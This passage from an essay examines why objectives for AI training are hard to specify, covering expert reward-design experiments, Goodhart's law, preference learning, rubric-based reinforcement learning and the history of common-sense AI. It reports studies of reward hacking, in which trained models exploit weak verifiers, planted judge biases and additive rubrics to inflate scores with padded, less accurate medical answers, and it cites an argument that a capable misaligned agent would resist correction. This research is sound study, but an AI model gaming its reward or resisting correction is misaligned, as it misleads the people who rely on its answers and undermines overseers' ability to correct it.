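These results give Etzioni's premise less support than they seem to. "Always move in the same direction" is a clear goal, and a program could check any finished journey against it. The designer can state the objective and only has to translate it into the format that standard methods accept. That does require someone to notice which part of the past matters and add it to the state, which is itself a small piece of specification.

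### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well experts specify a goal they fully understand. They recruited 30 people, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, and the ten best results earned a bonus.

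Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, with walls in between. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward was immediately available: 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the algorithms on offer could learn from it.

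Almost all participants (97%) instead added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent. More than half (53%) submitted a reward that failed for at least some positions of the food and water, where the best policy under the reward was not the best policy for the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

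One participant set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent can do better under these rewards by never eating, even though their ranking seems sensible. When the food and water are in opposite corners, they can be nine steps apart, and the agent has about a 60% chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food. It earns more by staying near the water and collecting 0.5 a step.

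Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by asking how good each situation was. But a learning algorithm maximises the total over time, so a modest reward that an agent can collect indefinitely may be worth more than a large one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% made any comment showing they had considered this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight error of this kind can have severe effects. In its example, reaching the real goal earns a reward of M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the designer also gives M/20 for each step the agent spends at an intermediate stage, the agent maximises its total reward by staying there forever. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonuses and ignored the race.

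Designers can add hints to a reward that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a method for doing this that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential φ(s), which is high near useful places, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step. An agent that arrives at the water gains a bonus, gets nothing more for staying and loses the bonus when it leaves.

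The study also found that experts tailor their rewards to the algorithm they are using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy case, 15 (68%) had earlier abandoned a reward that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment comparing thousands of rewards, changing a single setting of the learning algorithm almost completely reshuffled their ranking.

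Booth and colleagues' experiment shows that experts often write the wrong reward when it has to guide the learner as well as define success, even when the reward takes only four numbers to specify. They acknowledge that they studied only one task. Its goal was easy to state, so the experiment doesn't show that people lack objectives.

### Why a wrong objective raises no error

Many of the participants presumably left the session thinking their reward was correct, because a wrong objective, unlike a misspelt command in a program, produces no error message. *AI Finds A Way* notes that reward hacking often means optimising the objective exactly as specified. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the result with another standard, and if that standard is also a written objective, it may be wrong too.

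This is why people usually discover such errors late. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* notes that most known cases were discovered only after training or deployment. Booth and colleagues could count their participants' errors because they chose a task with a known true score, but they point out that specifying such a score is often hard in itself.

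One objection is that a person's judgement of the result can serve as the further standard. Half the participants noticed a mistake at least once and changed their reward because of it. One realised that too large a penalty for being hungry and thirsty would discourage the agent from ever leaving the water, since it would have to pass through that state on the way back. People can often recognise a bad outcome they failed to foresee, so the tacit knowledge that makes an objective hard to write also helps them correct it.

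But inspection can reveal a bad objective only in the cases people check. The food and water moved each time a participant trained a new agent, so participants who saw mostly easy layouts were unlikely to notice a reward that failed in the hard ones. The results that matter for Lipton's machine doctor may take years to appear, and a patient who does badly might have done worse under another treatment.

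### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

Maier and colleagues combine several of these difficulties into an argument about general-purpose AI:

1. Training never fully achieves the stated objective, because networks are finite, data are limited and training stops before it reaches the optimum.
2. The stated objective differs from what the developers want, because nobody can write all of that down.
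3. Under strong optimisation, such a gap can make further optimisation harmful, and nobody can tell in advance when this will happen.
4. A capable agent with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, so the harm might be irreversible.

They conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on how far they optimise such systems.

The third step relies on a theorem by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Let G be the true goal, M the measure and ξ = M − G the discrepancy between them. The value of G when M is very high depends on how common extreme values of ξ are. Suppose a firm hires whoever scores highest on a test. If the test's errors are occasionally enormous, the top scorer among a million applicants probably owes the score to such an error. If enormous talent is more common than enormous error, the top scorer is probably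 very talented. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when increasing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. In later work, Majka and El-Mhamdi call the favourable case benign.

Maier and colleagues regard the strong case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. This means a discrepancy can arise in many ways, but not necessarily that extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme successes, as the theorem requires. They acknowledge that the results hold only for particular families of distributions, and that nobody can know which distributions are relevant to a real system. If so, nobody can know that the strong case is the likely one.

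They define the weak case, in which optimisation becomes "useless", by a correlation between M and G that falls towards zero among the highest-scoring candidates. But choosing candidates with higher scores can still increase G on average. If G and ξ are independent and follow the same bell curve, the correlation falls towards zero, yet the expected value of G for a given M is always half of M.

The first step is also in some tension with the third. If training falls well short of its objective, it puts less pressure on the proxy than Maier and colleagues assume in the third step. They can answer that limited data create a further gap between what training optimises and what developers want, but the other two sources of error, finite networks and incomplete training, might reduce this pressure.

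The conclusion is also hard to apply in practice. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But they argue that nobody can locate the point where optimisation turns harmful, so there is no known point from which to measure the margin. An owner who sees only the café's rating cannot tell that 4.0 is the right place to stop. Stopping at 3.5 would give up most of the possible improvement, and stopping at 4.8 would be too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot may behave in the worst possible way, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.

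Their alternative is to keep checking the results and revising the proxy, which doesn't require anyone to know the turning point in advance. The café's owner, for example, can look at the floor. Maier and colleagues answer in their fourth step that checking fails if the system can prevent people from correcting it, or if the damage is done before they look. The case for a limit therefore depends more on that step than on Goodhart's law, and the step is disputed. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that capable agents would inevitably try to preserve themselves and resist correction.

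## Learning the objective from human judgement

The argument's third premise is that deep learning cannot supply its own objective, so people have to. The main reply is that people can supply judgements instead and let a machine fit an objective to them. They might collect examples of good work, choose the better of two answers, or grade answers against written criteria, none of which requires a formula for what makes an answer good. Developers now train language models in all three ways, so there is a lot of evidence about how well this works.

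### Rules and examples

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning From Learning Machines*, make the general case for this approach. They claim that implicit specifications work better than explicit ones for functions that people grasp intuitively but cannot reduce to a few formal rules, and they think morally good behaviour is one such function. An explicit specification is a hard rule, such as a speed limit, while an implicit one might be a score computed from examples, a social norm, or a broad legal principle that a judge has to interpret. They apply the argument to corporations as well as machines, since both maximise an objective under constraints.

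LaCroix and Bengio's main evidence is the record of deep learning. Earlier AI relied on rules that people wrote, and it did badly at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which people do without knowing how. Networks trained on examples did much better. LaCroix and Bengio illustrate the difference with a passage by Hemingway that Google Translate turned from Japanese back into English. The old version produced "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude", while the new one, a deep network, produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude". The old version was a statistical program that also learned from examples, so the illustration doesn't quite fit.

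They also cite the mathematical result that many networks compute a function made of linear pieces, and that the number of pieces can grow exponentially as layers are added. In principle, someone could rewrite such a network as a rulebook with one simple formula for each region of possible inputs, but the rulebook could be too long for anyone to write.

This is a good reason not to write down how to translate. It is a weaker reason to think that machines can do without a written objective, because the translation network had one. Its developers chose the score it was trained to maximise, which was the probability it gave to human translations. Deep learning replaced only the rules for producing a translation. Answering the third premise requires showing that machines can learn the scoring rule from examples too.

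LaCroix and Bengio also argue that an optimiser working under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules allow. They rely on a theorem that if a linear programming problem has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region. Suppose a factory earns £3,000 per tonne of paint and £2,000 per tonne of varnish, and its permit allows 4 tonnes of paint a day and 6 tonnes in total. The most profitable plan is 4 tonnes of paint and 2 of varnish, which reaches both limits. If the permit sets the paint limit slightly too high, the factory will produce slightly too much paint.

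The theorem requires the objective to be a weighted sum. If extra paint lowers the price, so that *a* tonnes earn 6a − a² thousand pounds, the factory does best with 2 tonnes of paint and 4 of varnish, well below its paint limit. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that the result does not hold in general, but add that people often solve harder problems by reducing them to simpler ones of this type. Neural networks and corporations rarely have linear objectives, so we can learn little about them from the theorem itself.

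They also argue that if a company could raise its profits by removing a law, it must already be operating at the limit of what that law allows, and that corporate lobbying suggests many companies are. This inference is plausible for pollution limits but doesn't always hold. A developer might build five storeys under a ten-storey limit, because a slightly taller building wouldn't cover the cost of deeper foundations, and still lobby for permission to build forty.

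A more modest version of the claim seems right. Errors matter most in rules that change what an optimiser does, because the optimiser can often exploit them. But an implicit standard offers less protection than LaCroix and Bengio suggest. They concede that checking an implicit rule takes human judgement and can't be done mechanically by a program. An optimiser may need millions of checks, so developers usually replace the human judge with a model of the judge. The optimiser can then exploit errors in that model.

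### Turning comparisons into scores

The most common way to build a model of a judge is **preference learning**, which has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge, often a paid rater, picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits many thousands of such choices.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score well.

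The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a judge prefers A, and that probability approaches 100% as A's lead over B grows. If 80% of judges prefer A, rearranging the formula gives e^(r_A − r_B) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the scores differ by ln 4, about 1.39.

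In practice, the training program computes the loss −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) for every comparison and adjusts the reward model to lower it, rather than solving this equation for each pair. A wider gap between A and B lowers the loss on the 80% of comparisons that A won and raises it on the 20% that A lost. The two effects balance at a gap of 1.39.

The formula also predicts preferences between answers that nobody has compared. If 80% of judges prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then A's score is 2.77 above C's, and the formula predicts that 94% would prefer A to C. A limited number of comparisons can therefore produce a score for every answer.

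In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The training maximises

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where y is the answer to prompt x, π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and current models give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Preference learning is a large part of why machines became good conversation partners without anyone settling what a conversation is for. Raters could recognise kindness and informativeness even though Lipton could not quantify them. People still supply the objective by making the comparisons and choosing the formula and β, but they don't have to provide the explicit statement of it that Etzioni and Lipton thought was missing.

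### What the comparisons leave open

The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any of the predicted choices, so a score cannot show whether an answer is good enough. Minsky made the same point about a program that can only compare two attempts.

A more serious problem is that the comparisons provide little information about answers unlike those the judges saw. Suppose the answers ranged from 50 to 200 words, and judges usually preferred the longer one because it contained more useful detail. A reward model that scores length would fit these choices about as well as one that scores useful detail. The two models would give different scores to 2,000 words of repetition, but no judge has seen an answer like that. The language model can easily write one, and training will push it to do so if the reward model scores length. *Scoring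 Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that earlier research found reward models prone to length bias. Developers can ask judges to compare the new answers and retrain the reward model, but further training may then produce another kind of answer that nobody has compared.

The formula also doesn't distinguish disagreement among judges from mistakes. An 80% preference for A might mean that every judge finds A slightly better and sometimes chooses B by mistake, or that A suits four-fifths of people and is useless to the rest. The gap is 1.39 in both cases. Lipton's machine doctor could therefore apply the majority's trade-off between keeping a limb and living longer to a patient who would choose differently. A reward model can take information about the patient into account only if developers collect it along with the comparisons.

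Sometimes no set of scores can represent what the judges prefer. Suppose a third of them rank three freeway routes in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three routes the same score, even though no judge is indifferent. Rittel and Webber argued that no analysis will produce an objective that everyone has to accept. This applies to preference learning too, because somebody still chooses the judges, instructs them and decides how much each one's choices count.

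### Telling preferences from mistakes

A machine could also try to learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. They model a person's behaviour π as p(R), where the reward R is what the person wants and the planner p is how the person turns wants into actions. An observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce it.

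Suppose a chess player loses her queen. She may have wanted to win and made a mistake, or wanted to lose the queen and played perfectly. She may also have wanted to keep it and chosen the worst possible way to do so, or wanted nothing and moved out of habit. We can extend each explanation to fit everything she ever does, so further observation won't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest account that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help, because some of the absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. "She wants exactly what she does" takes one line. A realistic account is probably more complicated, because it has to describe her goals and also her forgetfulness, overconfidence and other biases.

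The usual reply is that nobody interprets behaviour without assumptions. We assume that chess players want to win and that a groan after a move signals a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that a machine needs such assumptions but cannot get them from the behaviour. The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that judges usually choose the better answer and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If judges consistently fall for flattery, the formula represents this error as a preference for flattery.

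Another reply is that a machine could learn people's biases as well as their goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated agents, using extra assumptions to make the problem solvable. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

A machine might also ask people what they want. Speech is formally just more behaviour, so the theorem still applies, but it is safer to assume that people mostly mean what they say than that they mostly act in their own interest. The theorem seems to matter little where mistakes are rare or easy to recognise. It matters more when a patient keeps skipping a medicine, because the patient may be forgetful or may have decided that the side effects aren't worth it.

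### How learned scores fail under pressure

A reward model that predicts human judgements well can still fail when a language model is optimised hard against it, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Consulting people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its comparison labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

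The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest method, in which the language model writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

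The experiment tested how well a small model copies a known judge, so it did not test whether the judge was right. Researchers have since tried averaging several reward models and separating out the part of the score that depends on the answer's length. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a newer kind of reward, in which a judge grades answers against written criteria.

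### Rubrics as rewards

A reward model produces a single number, and it's hard to tell what the number depends on. A rubric is easier to inspect because it lists the criteria and their weights. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a rubric, and a second language model, the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, positive weights mark things a good answer should do and negative weights mark things it should avoid. If g is 1 when a criterion holds and 0 when it does not, the reward is

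R = (Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w|.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a rubric gives 5 points for saying that a very young baby needs urgent care and 2 points each for explaining how to take a temperature, listing signs of dehydration and suggesting fluids. Recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, has a weight of −3, so an answer earns 3 points by not recommending it. A short answer that mentions only urgent care scores (5 + 3)/14 = 0.57, while a long one that leaves out urgent care but covers the other three topics and doesn't recommend aspirin scores (2 + 2 + 2 + 3)/14 = 0.64.

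Rubrics partly return to the explicit rules that LaCroix and Bengio distrust, although the verifier can interpret a vague criterion such as "uses clear language". There is some evidence that splitting a judgement into criteria loses part of what the judge knows. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of expert legal work that tried to recover a known quality ranking. Comparing pieces of work in pairs gave a rank correlation of 0.908 with that ranking (1 would be a perfect match), while scoring them against rubrics gave only 0.150. We would expect this if lawyers recognise good work more easily than they can describe it.

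Chen and colleagues also report a theorem that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible true reward is uncorrelated with the resulting score. For example, a rubric may check whether an answer mentions a dose and its side effects when all that matters is whether the dose is right. The theorem is a better argument against using one rubric for everything than against writing a rubric for each question, since it doesn't show that a rubric written for a particular question will fail on that question.

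### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubric training improves answers or only raises their scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another, keeping everything else the same. They then regraded the answers with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On individual criteria, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. The strong verifier agreed 92% of the time in both.

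Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They called a new credit wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and calculated what share of the new credits' total weight was wrong. If the new credits had weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel rejected only the one worth 3, the share would be 30%.

With the weak verifier, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The verifier's own score kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, since a credit counted as wrong only when the whole panel agreed it was. Larger versions of Qwen, up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise with the weak verifier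 in medicine.

Both verifiers tended to make the same mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake, in 33% of the 53,447 cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The verifiers also credited claims that an answer had only implied, and accepted answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

In a side result, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the original model the medical rubric along with the question, and its answers scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric they scored 0.25, and training with the weak verifier never raised this above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were, so on these tasks giving it the objective raised its score far more than this training did.

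In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge to study how a model comes to exploit them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, phrases of blessing or praise for itself. Reward hacking appeared in six of their eight settings. It began after 68 training steps for blessings in medical answers, but only after 460 for self-praise. The model adopted features sooner if they already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with those answers. If this holds more widely, models will first exploit the weaknesses that reward features most easily mistaken for quality.

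### When rubric and overall judgement disagree

Even a perfect verifier would not show whether the rubric is right. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric on 500 medical prompts, using the model trained with the strong verifier. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. Excluding ties, the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it on 304 of 432 prompts.

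The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Overall quality fell even after training with the better verifier, though the fall was roughly twice as large with the weak one.

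The judges without a rubric still had instructions, though. Their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table, with instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they are another specification, and they penalise just the kind of answer that the training produced. The judges were also language models, although their grades on individual criteria matched those of human experts fairly well.

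Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easier to list what an answer should include than everything it should avoid. A doctor can name the symptoms an answer should mention, but an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false in too many ways to list. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight was on things to include and 8.6% on errors or things to avoid. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

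Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "include" criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not change with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than from making them less carefully. To show that the imbalance causes the harm, they would have to change the balance of the rubrics and train again, which they did not do. They also trained only one model in each setting.

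Other evidence seems to contradict the suggestion. For tasks with many acceptable answers, Chen and colleagues describe a method that counts an answer's errors instead of its merits. Its developers found errors easier to list than merits. The two may be compatible, because finding the mistakes in an existing answer is easier than predicting every mistake a model might make.

### The effect of adding up criteria

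*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to how rubrics combine their criteria. In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters. In the fever example, the long answer outscores the short one even though it never mentions urgent care. A model can learn to add a reminder about fluids much more easily than to decide who needs a hospital.

The study trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'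 criteria for that case.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test changed the score by only 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, less than the gain of about one point that a harmless paraphrase could produce.

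To test their explanation, they kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, awarding a group's points only if an answer met every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group might contain the criteria on urgent care and avoiding aspirin, worth 8 points together, and another the three on home care, worth 6. The short answer would still score 8/14, or 0.57, but the long one would drop to 6/14, or 0.43.

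This regrouping recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The regrouping result is better evidence of a cause than Mahmoud and colleagues had, because the researchers changed one thing and trained again. The remaining two-thirds or so of the loss may have other causes, including missing criteria about what to avoid.

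The harm also depended on the subject. When judging without a rubric, both of the study's judges preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time. Both also preferred its dialogue, though one only narrowly, and they disagreed about its science answers. Rubric training seems most dangerous in fields like medicine, where one omission can make the rest of an answer worthless.

### Remedies tried in 2026

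The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives each group a sentence describing something that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing the score on the detailed criteria, but 36.8 was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, instead penalise padding and errors. They split an answer into sentences and measure precision, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, they divide one unit of credit for each rubric criterion among the sentences that address it, so five sentences about fluids get a fifth each. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. The reward combines precision, P, with the share of the rubric covered, R. With equal emphasis on both, it is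 2PR/(P + R). An answer that covers 90% of the rubric with 30% precision scores 0.45, while one that covers 80% with 70% precision scores 0.75.

This produced the largest improvement of any of these remedies. With the ordinary rubric reward, the trained model's answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time on medical prompts. With the new reward, they won 68.0% of the time and were much shorter. But Ryu and colleagues used the same judging prompt as Mahmoud and colleagues, which favours concise, accurate answers, so they trained the model for roughly the same qualities it was judged on. They report that the model still won under other judging prompts. The new reward also counts a sentence as necessary only if it addresses a rubric criterion, so it would treat a useful warning as padding if the rubric's author forgot to include it.

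Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. They compared the cheap judge used in training with a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out at each step. The peaks were about equally high, so the method slowed the decline without making the best model much better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers did worse than ordinary training.

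A program can check some criteria exactly, such as whether an answer gives the right time or number. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train a model to answer questions about images. A language model copies the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two values. On answers designed to fool the grader, this reduced undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0%. The complete method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by about 1 to 2 points over training that checked only the final answer. The method helps least with criteria that need judgement, which are the reason for using rubrics.

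Developers could also stop training when reward hacking begins, if they could detect it, though this wouldn't fix the rubric. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They took answers written with access to the rubric and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them with and without the rubric in its input. Training is probably still useful as long as the gap between those probabilities keeps shrinking.

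*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in rubrics before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a way to revise criteria during training in response to the model's errors. In a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons cited by Chen and colleagues, replacing rubrics written by language models with human-written ones improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length, and tended to leave out requirements too obvious to mention, such as whether the task was possible. Giving the models more computing time did not close the gap.

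## Common sense as the test case

Requirements too obvious to mention are a matter of common sense. According to the argument's fourth premise, common sense is a problem whose objective can't be stated. That was a reasonable description in 2016. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense by training on an objective that doesn't specify it, although researchers disagree about how much. Since February 2026, much of the disagreement has been about how models answer a question about whether to walk to a car wash.

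### Facts that nobody writes down

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives these examples of common sense: people have to be awake to eat; they can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He points out that even children's encyclopedias seldom contain such statements, because authors assume that every reader knows them. Many also have exceptions, such as a surgeon seeing a patient's heart, so a complete list would have to include the circumstances in which each statement holds.

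Programs that reason with such facts run into the **frame problem**, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can conclude only that it is in the garden, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

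Programmers can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but with M actions and N properties they need almost M × N of these rules, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. They want a single default instead, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this default, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion in classical logic, and the default must allow exceptions, such as an object changing colour when someone moves it into a pot of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow such exceptions, and they have more or less solved this version of the problem.

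Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem, which is how a machine could tell what is relevant. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, along with any spoon in it, but the temperature of the room has not changed. A robot that knew as much as a person could not check every belief each time it moved an arm, so it would have to check only the relevant ones. But relevance depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

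Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the situation don't help, because the robot would need further rules about which features to look at, and so on without end. Jerry Fodor argued that anything might turn out to be relevant, and compared the robot's difficulty in knowing when to stop thinking to Hamlet's. One reply is that people overlook things too, so a robot could use rough shortcuts and accept some mistakes. Fodor answered that somebody would still have to decide what the shortcuts ignore, which was the original question.

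Common sense seemed to have no objective function because a program would already need common sense to score an answer for it. The program would have to know which of countless unstated facts bear on the situation.

### Forty years of writing rules

Douglas Lenat believed that programs could not learn common sense by reading, because they needed it to read. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions. So in 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began entering the knowledge by hand. They aimed for about a million facts, which they expected would be enough for their system, Cyc, to gather the rest from text.

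By 1995, a person-century of work had gone into Cyc, which contained about a million handwritten rules covering 100,000 concepts. The team had found that each rule needed a context, such as a wedding or a camping trip, because a rule that holds in one context may fail in another. Lenat expected Cyc to improve many ordinary programs. A spelling checker, for example, could correct "sock" to "dock" in a sentence about someone resting his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock", even though the words "sock" and "toes" often occur together in text.

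In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu estimates that it took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work over 40 years. By then Cyc had 30 million rules, but Liu sees no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent. Liu also describes the company behind it as secretive and insular.

Etzioni argued in his interview with Ford that Cyc had no way to measure its progress. Lenat himself called the number of rules a red herring, since one general rule that professions rarely overlap could replace a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". The team could keep adding knowledge, but it had no objective function to show whether the additions helped.

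### A benchmark before the knowledge

The Allen Institute tried to create the missing measure of common sense. In 2018 it announced Project Alexandria, part of a $125 million initiative by its founder, Paul Allen. According to GeekWire, the project would set benchmarks for common sense, ask large numbers of people how they use it, and compile the results for other programs to draw on. Etzioni described the same approach to Ford under the name Project Mosaic. The institute would first define a test, which Etzioni called "not a trivial undertaking", and then try to raise programs' scores on it.

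The institute had come to the subject through school exams. Its science program did better than the several thousand teams in a public competition, but still scored about a D on a full test. One typical question asked whether a plant in a dark room would grow faster if someone moved it nearer the window. Photosynthesis was easy to represent at a sixth-grade level, but the program struggled to infer that a plant nearer the window gets more light.

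Etzioni also thought that AI systems would need common sense to be safe. He asked how a system could follow an instruction to do no harm if it didn't know what harm was, and said that harm was too complex and ambiguous to treat as all or nothing. Common sense is itself a problem without an objective, but if he is right, a machine that had it could also fill in many of the requirements that people leave out of other objectives, such as the parcel firm's wish to have its driver home safely.

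Etzioni told GeekWire that the best definition of common sense the institute had found was the knowledge that nearly all people have and nearly all machines lack. This gives a good idea of what he had in mind in 2018, but it would be a bad specification because anything that machines learn would stop counting as common sense, so no machine could ever be shown to have it.

### The trophy and the suitcase

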